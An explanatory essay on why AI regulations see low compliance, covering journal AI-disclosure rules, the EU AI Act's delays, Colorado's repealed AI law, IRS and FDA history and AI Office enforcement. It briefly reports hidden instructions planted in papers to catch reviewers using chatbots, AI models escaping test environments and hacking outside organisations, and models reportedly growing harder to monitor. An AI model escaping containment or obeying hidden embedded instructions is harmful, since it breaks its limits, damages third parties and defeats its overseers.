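Many scientific journals require authors to state that they used AI to write a paper. This takes much less work than an audit, usually only one or two sentences, and editors can reject or retract a paper if its authors conceal their use of AI. The scope of these rules is also uncertain. Springer Nature, a large publisher, exempts help with grammar and style, but an author who asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph may get back one with different arguments.

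He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, studied 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, most often requiring authors to disclose its use. Estimated AI use grew no more slowly in those journals than in the rest. He and Bu also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI.

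Unlike hiring software, AI writing tools leave traces in the published text. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) measured how sharply the use of words that chatbots favour, such as "delves", had increased, and estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 were written with the help of AI. If that share applied to the 75,000 papers, about 10,000 would have involved AI, over a hundred times the number that disclosed it.

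This still isn't a violation rate, because some journals had no disclosure rule, some authors only corrected their grammar, and others may have disclosed their use in a submission form that readers never see. But the gap is so large that these exceptions are unlikely to account for all of it. An estimate for thousands of papers can't identify which ones used AI. Null compliance is still a smaller problem here than in New York, because researchers can estimate how many people the rule might cover.

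The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. *Nature* reported in 2025 that the association had run a detection program on submissions to its ten journals and found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024. Fewer than a quarter of those papers' authors had disclosed AI use. That rate is low but much higher than 0.1%, perhaps partly because every author faced the question at submission.

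### What authors and students expect to happen

Authors could be staying silent because they doubt they will be detected, and for individual papers they are often right. A detection program gives a probability, so an editor who relies on it to accuse an author may be wrong. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven early detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers. Newer programs make far fewer mistakes, but an author can still deny using AI, and the editor has no other proof.

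Conference organisers have found one way to prove that a reviewer used AI. In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A chatbot that read the file would add particular phrases to its review. The organisers then rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the agreement. The method catches people who paste a whole document into a chatbot, but it can't detect AI use by authors, because they write their own files.

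There is little direct evidence of what authors believe about detection, and somewhat more about what students believe. Gonsalves (2024), in *Addressing student non-compliance in AI use declarations*, studied a London business school where coursework had to include a declaration of AI use. Up to 74% of the students did not declare their AI use. They mentioned fear of academic consequences, unclear guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and the behaviour of other students. Inconsistent enforcement fits the claim that low expectations of enforcement reduce compliance. Fear of consequences fits it less well, because those students thought honesty would get them into trouble.

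Authors have reason to fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* and found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who said nothing. Suppose an author thinks that disclosure would raise the chance of rejection by five percentage points, while silence has a 1% chance of being detected, and detection means certain rejection. Silence is then the safer choice, even if the author takes the rule seriously and expects a severe penalty if caught. Editors could make disclosure safer by raising the chance of detection above 5%, or by convincing authors that disclosure doesn't count against a paper.

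The stigma may also depend on how many others disclose. When one paper in a thousand mentions using AI, the authors who mention it stand out. If half of all papers mentioned it, a reviewer would learn very little from a disclosure. Low disclosure can therefore sustain itself even if authors have no opinion about enforcement. The experiments measured reactions to individual disclosures, so they don't show how quickly the stigma would fade if disclosure became common.

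## AI laws postponed or repealed before they applied

Firms can escape a law without breaking it if lawmakers postpone or repeal it before it applies, and the firms' own lack of preparation may help cause this. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law.

The size of the regulator's staff doesn't matter when a law is postponed or repealed before it applies, because nobody can violate a law that hasn't taken effect. This political version of the claim that expectations of unenforceability become self-fulfilling depends on four premises.

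1. Firms that expect a postponement put off preparing.
2. Lawmakers see that many firms are unprepared and treat this as a reason to postpone.
3. The postponement leaves firms that waited better off than firms that prepared.
4. Firms therefore believe the next deadline less and prepare even later.

Suppose a company would pay €400,000 to get its hiring software ready for the original date. If it waits and the date holds, rushed work and lost sales bring the cost to €700,000. If it waits and lawmakers postpone the date, it can do the work later for €300,000, with better guidance. Waiting is cheaper on average if the company thinks a postponement is more than 75% likely. These figures are invented, but they show that a firm can have good commercial reasons to wait without wanting to undermine the law.

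### Why lawmakers give way at the deadline

A government may sincerely intend to keep a deadline and still prefer to drop it when the day comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain where the government would rather nobody lived. People would stay away if they knew that the government would never build dams. But they know it will pay for dams once enough of them live there, so they build houses and the government then pays for the dams.

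In Kydland and Prescott's analysis, a later policy has two effects:

Total effect = effect on people whose earlier choices are now fixed + effect on those earlier choices, which people made while expecting the policy

A government that decides at the deadline considers only how its decision will affect what happens from then on, because it can't change what people have already done. Kydland and Prescott point out that such a government may choose badly even if it judges the whole future correctly, because nothing makes it take into account how people behaved while they were waiting for its decision.

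The table applies this to an AI law. The scores are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the public.

| | Lawmakers keep the date | Lawmakers postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Most firms are ready | 10 | 6 |
| Most firms are not ready | −5 | 0 |

If most firms are ready for an AI law, lawmakers do better to keep the date it takes effect. If most are not, they do better to postpone, because otherwise employers and hospitals might have to switch off software they depend on. An expectation of postponement is therefore self-fulfilling if it leads most firms not to prepare. But if essential technical standards were missing, and this made keeping the date worse than postponing even with well-prepared firms, lawmakers would postpone in either case. The expectation would then be accurate but not self-fulfilling.

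Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that takes the later choice away from the government. A legislature can hardly bind itself this way, since it can amend its own laws, but a slow procedure makes amending them harder. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a trade association for the digital industry, gives an average of about 20 months for EU legislative procedures between 2019 and 2024. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties took about eight months.

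### The EU's high-risk duties

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to control the quality of their data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026 to standalone systems, such as software that scores job applicants, and a year later to AI built into regulated products.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. It said its consultations had revealed delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that certify products, as well as a lack of harmonised standards. These standards translate legal duties into concrete technical steps, and authorities presume that a company that follows them complies with the law.

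The Commission proposed that the duties start six months (for standalone systems) or 12 months (for products) after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final date for each group in case it never did. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council and the Parliament both rejected this trigger and chose fixed dates. The duties now apply to standalone systems from December 2, 2027 and to products from August 2, 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months, respectively. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline for standalone systems.

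The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to standards, guidance and national authorities not being ready on time. According to the regulation, these delays would have jeopardised the start of the duties and raised costs too much to justify the original date. All three are failures of public authorities and standards bodies, and the regulation does not cite firms having done too little as a reason.

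Industry had made much the same case. DIGITALEUROPE wrote in February 2026 that compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and working authorities. It wanted lawmakers to pass the delay quickly as a separate law and take more time over the other amendments. Lawmakers kept the delay and the other amendments in one package but adopted the dates DIGITALEUROPE had asked for.

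### How ready firms were

There seems to be no representative survey of how many firms were ready for August 2026. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, reports that 93% of companies affected by the AI Act expected a "rather" or "very" high effort to implement it. But this doesn't measure readiness, since a company that expects a lot of work may already have done half of it. The Commission's panel of small and medium-sized firms drew 106 written responses from across the EU, and it covered several digital laws at once.

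The Commission also did no impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options to compare. An assessment could have estimated how many firms were prepared and whether the others were waiting for standards or for a postponement. Without such figures, it is plausible but untested that firms put off preparing because they expected a delay.

### Whether readier firms would have saved the date

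A well-prepared provider could have met at least some of the duties in August 2026. In December 2025 the Commission reminded member states that providers can comply without harmonised standards, which are voluntary, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). But without the standards, a provider would have had to guess how an authority would read the law, and might have had to redo the work once they appeared. DIGITALEUROPE expected several standards only in late 2026 or 2027 and estimated that companies need at least 12 months to adopt a published standard.

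Firms also can't appoint national authorities or certification bodies. Under the counterfactual test, lawmakers would probably have postponed at least some of the duties even if firms had prepared as well as they could, so expecting a delay was mostly accurate.

If firms had been better prepared, the delay might have been shorter or narrower. A company that has already paid for compliance gains little from a postponement and loses its lead over slower competitors, so it has less reason to lobby for one. Company experts also help write the standards, which gives industry some influence over how soon they are finished. DIGITALEUROPE attributes the slow progress on standards to the novelty and complexity of the EU AI Act, which is enough to explain it even if no one deliberately stalled.

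Expectations of a postponement probably didn't cause the Commission's proposal, but they could have made it very hard to reject. After the Commission published it in November 2025, firms had good reason to stop preparing for August, since the EU's own executive wanted a later date. The more firms stopped, the more harm lawmakers would have caused by rejecting the delay in July. Nobody has measured how many firms stopped preparing during those months.

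The third premise, that the delay rewarded those who waited, has better support. Under the European Union's amended rules, a provider that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The postponement therefore gave providers 16 more months to launch standalone systems under this exemption. A firm that spent money on compliance in 2025 got no comparable benefit, though it may have ended up with a better product.

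It is unknown whether firms believe the new dates, but they have some reason to doubt them. Under the regulation, the Commission is to have support measures ready in good time "to avoid further delays", but its deadline for guidance on monitoring systems after their sale is September 2, 2027, only three months before the duties start. If companies do need 12 months to adopt a standard, any standard for standalone systems published after December 2, 2026 will leave them too little time. Industry could make the same argument in 2027, and it would again be partly true.

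### Duties whose dates held

The EU's amendment to the AI Act did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose AI models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The AI Office received its powers to enforce them in August 2026, as planned.

The duties on general-purpose models also had no harmonised standards, but a code of practice supported them instead, as DIGITALEUROPE mentions in a footnote. Lawmakers therefore don't have to postpone duties that lack standards if somebody writes a workable substitute. Writing one was easier for general-purpose models because they have few developers and a single enforcer, the AI Office, which already existed. High-risk duties cover many kinds of systems and depend on authorities in 27 countries.

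Lawmakers also gave industry much less than it wanted on transparency. DIGITALEUROPE asked for a 12-month grace period for companies that provide or use AI, covering all the main duties to disclose AI-generated content and chatbots. The Commission proposed six months, only for the duty to mark AI-generated content and only for systems already on the market. The final text allowed four months. The new transparency rules took effect on August 2, two days after Bitkom's president complained that too many questions were still open for companies to implement them with legal certainty.

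Lawmakers weakened one duty that already applied, the Act's requirement that companies ensure staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Commission wanted to end this binding duty, which it considered too vague for a rule that could lead to fines. Lawmakers kept a duty to support training but added that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The Digital Omnibus left the EU's deadlines for general-purpose models in place and largely kept those for transparency, so firms could not assume that every EU deadline was negotiable. They can better predict whether a deadline will hold by checking whether the standards, guidance and authorities that the duty depends on exist a year before it applies.

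### When a delay makes a rule easier to enforce

Postponing a rule can make it easier to enforce. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish its work. Once a standard exists, an authority can compare a company's documents with a list of concrete steps instead of arguing about what a general duty means. If this raised the chance of proving a violation from 50% to 80%, the expected sanction would rise by 60% with the same staff and fines.

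Keeping the August 2026 start date for the high-risk duties could also have damaged the law's credibility. In countries without a working authority, firms would have violated the duties openly and without consequence. With a postponement, firms at least don't learn that they can get away with breaking a law in force.

The Digital Omnibus also moved supervision of some AI systems from member states to the AI Office. The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for this work, whereas member states would have needed 117 in total. If that estimate is right, the amendment reduced the staff needed to supervise those systems, as well as delaying their supervision.

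A delay helps only if the standards committee uses the time to finish its work and national authorities use it to hire inspectors. If firms use it only to sell more systems that will be exempt, the authorities will have fewer systems to enforce the rules against in December 2027. People treated unfairly by high-risk systems in the meantime also go without the Act's protection.

### Colorado's two start dates

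Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI law in May 2024 while expressing reservations about it. The law was due to apply from February 1, 2026, and would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent their AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Companies using such systems would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

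Polis and the technology industry had called for changes to the law since the day he signed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Attempts to amend it failed in the regular legislative session of 2025, and legislators took it up again in a special session later that year. The start date moved to June 30, 2026.

*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, by Levi and Ghaemmaghami, describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump criticised the Colorado law and told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, Governor Polis published a plan to drop the bias audits and focus on transparency.

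On April 9 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. xAI also argued that the law restricted its freedom of speech. A company fully prepared to comply could have made the same arguments.

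Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, didn't insist on enforcing the law in the meantime, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ joins xAI in lawsuit challenging Colorado AI Act* describes him as already sceptical of it. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines, and on April 27 a magistrate judge temporarily barred him from starting any investigation or other enforcement. The legislature then had two weeks left in its session and no bill to revise the law. It passed one, SB 26-189, just before the session ended, and Polis signed it on May 14.

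*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change, lists the duties removed: taking care to avoid discrimination, running risk management programmes, carrying out impact assessments and reporting to the attorney general. Any company that had already built such a programme to comply with the law had prepared for duties that would never apply. Companies that had waited avoided the expense entirely, so they gained more than they would have from a delay.

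### What stopped the first Colorado law

Better preparation by companies would probably not have saved Colorado's law. It might have weakened the industry's argument that the requirements were unworkable, and some legislators might have resisted a rewrite. But it would not have answered the constitutional objections, changed the Trump administration's policy or removed the governor's worry about innovation. A Colorado company that expected in 2024 never to have to comply with the law as signed was right, mostly for reasons unrelated to how many other companies were preparing.

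| Cause | EU high-risk duties | Colorado's 2024 law | Would readier firms have removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing standards or guidance | A main official reason | Not a main reason | No |
| Missing authorities | An official reason | No, the attorney general was in place | No |
| Litigation | No | Yes, from April 2026 | No |
| Federal pressure | Not applicable | Yes, by December 2025 | No |
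| Doubts of the executive | Yes, the Commission proposed the delay | Yes, the governor's from the start | Partly in the EU, probably not in Colorado |
| Lobbying | Yes | Yes, from the start | Partly |
| Unprepared firms | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the new law was probably a response to the lawsuit and the federal opposition. Neither can explain the first delay, which came before the executive order and the suit. In 2026, these pressures may have determined how much of the original law survived, or only made legislators act before the session ended. The governor, the industry, xAI and the federal government all wanted the law weakened, so it is hard to tell which of them was necessary for that to happen.

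### A start date without enforcement

The replacement law applies from January 1, 2027, if the attorney general finishes the detailed rules by then. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups objected to the tight schedule in October. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for the duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules appear. Such requests resemble the fourth premise, in which each delay leads to hopes of another, but a firm can ask for more time and still prepare for the existing date. Consumer groups, including EPIC, complained that the draft rules would let companies avoid responsibility. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the start date.

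Even if the law starts on time, the attorney general may be unable to enforce it at first. The April ruling, the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), also covers any law that replaced the old one in the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October.

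If the attorney general adopts the rules on December 15, xAI has until January 12 to file its request. If the court then decides on April 1, no authority can punish any company for anything it did before April 16, whether or not xAI wins.

The new law dropped many of the provisions that xAI had challenged, so some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot, and the parties could agree to end the suspension earlier. Unless they do, a company that expects no penalty for ignoring the law in January 2027 will be right, regardless of how well other companies have prepared.

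## Whether low compliance weakens regulators

The fourth step of the claim is that non-compliance itself weakens a regulator until it could not enforce the rule even if it tried. Colorado's attorney general can't yet enforce the state's AI law, but that is because of a lawsuit, and companies had no chance to break the law first.

### Five parts of regulatory capacity

Non-compliance can strengthen or weaken each part of a regulator's capacity. That capacity includes court precedents, because they settle how far the regulator's legal powers reach.

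| Part of capacity | How non-compliance could reduce it | How non-compliance could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | The agency finishes few cases and has little to show for its budget | Known violations justify a larger budget |
| Technical skill | Investigators without cases leave or never gain experience | Investigators learn by working on violations |
| Information from compliant firms | Fewer firms file reports or complain about competitors | Victims and insiders come forward |
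| Legal precedents | Firms that wrongly claim an exemption never face a court | The agency has cases it can take to court |
| Political backing | Legislators drop a rule that hardly anyone follows | A scandal creates demand for enforcement |

How low compliance affects a regulator's staff and budget depends largely on whether anyone can see the violations. New York's consumer agency received two complaints about hiring software in two years and took this as a sign that little was wrong. An agency with so few complaints has no good argument for hiring inspectors, even if most employers are breaking the law.

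Regulators develop skill and set precedents by pursuing violations, so a regulator whose industry complies perfectly gains neither. But violations help a regulator only if it has the staff to pursue them, and a badly prepared first case can end in a ruling that narrows the law for everyone.

Widespread non-compliance is most likely to weaken regulators by reducing the information they have. If 90 of 100 similar firms file honest reports, an official can see what is normal and pick out the exceptions. If only ten file, the official can't tell whether those ten are typical. Firms that pay to comply also have a reason to report competitors that don't, and fewer firms have that reason when most cheat.

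Political backing can matter more than all the other factors, because legislators set a regulator's budget and powers. Mass non-compliance can end a rule, as when Britain's government abandoned the poll tax mainly because councils could no longer collect it. But the councils survived and went on to collect the tax that replaced it.

### The American tax agency since 2010

The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, lost much of its capacity in the 2010s. The Congressional Budget Office found in *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* (2020) that the agency's funding fell by 20% after inflation between 2010 and 2018, and its staff by 22%. Enforcement lost about 30% of its money and staff. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that the audit rate for individuals had dropped from 0.9% of returns for 2010 to 0.25% for 2019.

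Crowding can't explain this. If a growing number of tax evaders had overwhelmed the IRS, it would have done as many audits as before while each evader's risk fell. Instead, the IRS went from auditing almost 1.6 million individual returns in fiscal year 2010 to closing only about 505,000 audits of all kinds, including those of companies, in fiscal year 2024.

The IRS's estimates also show no rise in evasion. The agency estimated that taxpayers paid 83.6% of the tax they owed voluntarily and on time for 2011 to 2013, and 85% for 2014 to 2016. In October 2024 it projected 85% again for 2022. The unpaid amount grew from $441 billion a year to $696 billion, but the total tax owed grew just as fast.

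These figures can't rule out a later decline. The small rise between the first two periods may come from changes in method, and the projection for 2022 largely assumes that taxpayers behaved as they had in 2014 to 2016. If people started cheating more in 2019 because they noticed the lack of audits, the projection would not show it.

Compliance may also have held up because most of it never depended on audits. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers report to the agency and withhold tax from, but 55% of income that third parties rarely report. Even with a third as many audits as before, the IRS can still catch a false wage figure by computer because employers send it their own figures. If employers stopped, the IRS would lose that ability, so non-compliance by one group could destroy a regulator's capacity to check another. AI regulators have no comparable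 reports from third parties.

Congress cut the IRS budget for political reasons. Republicans who wanted lower federal spending won the House of Representatives in November 2010, and automatic cuts across the government followed in 2013. That May the IRS lost more support because of its own conduct, not that of taxpayers, when an inspector general reported that it had singled out applications from conservative groups for extra scrutiny.

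Non-compliance later helped the IRS grow. The Treasury cited nearly $600 billion a year in unpaid taxes when it asked for more enforcement money in 2021, and in August 2022 Congress granted the IRS about $80 billion over ten years, without any Republican votes. By March 2025 Congress had taken back about half. In June 2025 the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported that the agency had shrunk from about 102,000 to 76,000 employees within months, as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce.

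Both parties had the same estimate of unpaid tax and drew opposite conclusions from it. The Congressional Budget Office had calculated in 2020 that an extra $20 billion for enforcement over ten years would bring in $61 billion, but even this strong financial case did not protect the budget. Most AI regulators can't make that argument, because their work is not meant to raise revenue.

The IRS case therefore shows that a regulator can lose capacity for years, as the fourth step requires, but a change in political control caused the loss. The agency's capacity was also slow to recover. Audits kept falling in the first two years after the 2022 law, partly because new auditors need training before they can take on complicated returns.

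### The American drug regulator after the 1937 poisonings

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing whether the mixture was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), from the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how the agency sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They recovered most of the 240 gallons the company had made. Federal law at the time did not require drug companies to test for safety. The FDA could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

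Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933 and passed one in June 1938, less than a year after the deaths. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they could lawfully sell it, whereas under the old law an official first had to find a dangerous drug.

The case is strong evidence that a visible failure can enlarge a regulator's powers, but weaker evidence about the effect of non-compliance. Massengill had broken a labelling rule, but it had no duty to test. Congress responded to the deaths, and nobody had argued that so many drug companies were breaking the law that the FDA couldn't cope.

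Several features of the case also made a response likely. The victims and their families could be identified, a single company's product had caused the deaths, and a bill was already before Congress. By contrast, job applicants rejected by biased software usually don't know it, and newspapers can't list them. The case is also well known because the regulator grew, so it is weak evidence of how often failures have that result.

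### National authorities that still don't exist

The EU AI Act required each member state to name two kinds of authority by August 2, 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are on sale and can impose fines. A notifying authority approves the bodies that certify some high-risk systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most governments were behind schedule one week before the deadline.

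The 27 countries have caught up slowly. Eight had a listed contact point in March 2026, and on June 17 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, found that nine had designated both kinds of authority.

| Status in June 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
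| One authority appointed, or plans announced | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither designated | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

A more recent count looks much better, but it counts bodies rather than countries. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 bodies with duties under the Act in September, including 41 market surveillance authorities. Ireland alone had designated 15 market surveillance authorities, and the map covers three countries outside the EU. Some entries may also reflect what governments intend to do, since the map assigns governance models to Austria, Belgium and Estonia, which had appointed nobody in June. There seems to be no later count of countries comparable to the one from June.

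A designated authority may also have no staff to do the work. In August 2026 the European Commission said that effective enforcement would depend on governments giving these authorities adequate resources.

In this case, low compliance directly weakens enforcement, though the non-compliers are governments. Eighteen of 27 governments had not fully met their duty more than ten months after the deadline. The European Commission can open infringement procedures against them, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, but they had faced few consequences by June. Companies can't have caused the delay by breaking the high-risk rules, because lawmakers have postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

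### How many people work at the AI Office

The AI Office has added staff but still has few who can examine an advanced model. Published figures differ because they count different groups. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports a written answer from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to a member of the European Parliament. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a lower number for what the article calls the evaluation unit.

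| Group | Staff in mid-2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | More than 140 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Compliance unit and safety unit together | 71 | Politis |
| Safety unit | More than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| "Evaluation unit" | 36 | Stan |

The European Commission's list of the Office's units includes a safety unit but no evaluation unit, so the 36 people are probably all or most of the safety unit, counted at a different date. If so, about 30 people work in the compliance unit. The rest of the Office promotes research and innovation or coordinates policy.

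Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in these two units during 2027, which would raise their staff from 71 to about 111. Those 40 posts are still fewer than the 53 extra people the Commission thought it would need just to supervise the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus transferred to the Office. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 people in the two units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

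Citizenship rules and slow hiring, as well as money, have made it hard for the Office to recruit. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that the Office was offering salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million. Applicants had to be EU citizens, and hiring took so long that some accepted other jobs while they waited. The Office then had just over 125 people and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. Nine months later it was still well short of 160. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs and pay above normal civil service rates. It had about 250 people in August 2025, although it had no AI law to enforce.

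None of these problems depends on whether developers obey the AI Act. The growth in staff doesn't seem to be a response to violations either. The Office had been trying to expand since at least 2025, to prepare for powers whose starting date lawmakers had fixed in 2024. That was before the July 2026 news about AI models breaking into other companies' systems, and before ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of that month that the Office was adding 38 people.

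### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, and order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, sets out the procedure. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights and can require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators do. It can use these powers before it opens a formal proceeding, and in an urgent case it can also keep a model off the market at that stage. Before it imposes a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to comment on its preliminary findings.

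In its first month with these powers, the Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* reports that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and that such requests come before any decision on a formal investigation. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the Office, said the Office's approach had been "very cooperative" until then, and that the requests showed it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

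In July OpenAI, one of the developers, disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic, another of the developers, then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating both companies.

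According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of December 6, 2026, no formal proceeding or fine had been reported. On December 4, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's response that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

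The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and the models escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt this. If the Commission brings a case and wins, it will have a precedent that covers what developers do before they release a model. If it loses, every developer will know that the AI Office cannot regulate this part of its work. Until somebody brings a case, developers can act on whichever reading suits them.

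### Saying that the Act is enforced

"Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules," Virkkunen said in Dublin on October 14. Requests for information help the Office detect violations. The statement was accurate about detection, but developers could learn nothing from it about the later stages of enforcement.

Such statements are partly attempts to change what companies expect. They give a company little reason to revise its estimate, because a regulator that could never finish a case would say the same thing and could also send 30 letters. To persuade a careful company, a regulator would have to do something that a weak regulator couldn't.

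The easiest such action for the AI Office would be to fine a developer for ignoring a request for information or giving an incomplete or misleading reply. The Office would have to prove only that the answer was wrong or missing, not that the model is dangerous. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's other duties for general-purpose models: 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

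However, it would have to know that the answer was wrong. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example about the computing power a developer used or the results of its safety tests. The Commission has recognised the problem. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen announced a call for proposals to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, aiming to have it ready by 2027. A developer that reads this can conclude that the EU had limited capacity to evaluate models in 2026.

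A published result would also be credible, even if it cleared the company. So would commitments to specific changes, if the Commission made them legally binding. Lawfare warns that if the Office's talks with developers produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the rules won't be enforced.

The lack of fines after four months is very weak evidence about the AI Office's competence. The Commission's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, an EU law whose duties for the largest online platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened a formal proceeding against X, formerly Twitter, that December, and imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, two years later. A competent AI Office could easily need as long. The opening of proceedings is a better early sign. If the Commission opens them against OpenAI or Anthropic by January, it will have moved about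 as fast as it did against X, with a smaller and less experienced team.

A year without enforcement also doesn't prove that a developer is safe from a fine. The Commission has five years to impose one, counted from the end of the violation if the violation is a continuing one, and any step it takes in an investigation interrupts that period.

### Neither erosion nor growth yet

Low compliance has not weakened the AI Office, whose staff and powers increased in 2026. Nobody has published a measure of how well developers comply, however. Lawmakers had scheduled the new powers two years earlier and the Office was already hiring, so the increase isn't evidence that violations strengthen regulators.

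The July incidents have changed the political debate more than they have changed the Office. Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Other members of the European Parliament proposed adding liability rules to the Act. As in the 1937 poisonings, the failure was public, the companies were known, and it was doubtful whether existing law covered what they had done. But nobody died in the July incidents, and by early December lawmakers had not passed anything in response. Fear of falling behind other countries economically weighs against stricter regulation, and it had already helped to delay the high-risk rules.

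National authorities are weak because most governments have been slow to set them up. Authorities that don't exist yet can't lose capacity, so their record can't confirm the fourth step before the high-risk duties apply. If governments then leave the authorities short of staff, the shortage will support the fourth step only if governments are responding to companies ignoring the rules, rather than acting for reasons like those that led Congress to cut the IRS.

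## What can move firms from low to high compliance

Many of the national authorities that will enforce the EU AI Act may stay short of staff for years. An understaffed authority can still choose which firms to pursue first and warn them in advance, which under the right conditions can end mass violation without a larger budget. Legislators can also change a rule so that compliance depends less on what firms believe about the regulator.

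### Ten firms at a time

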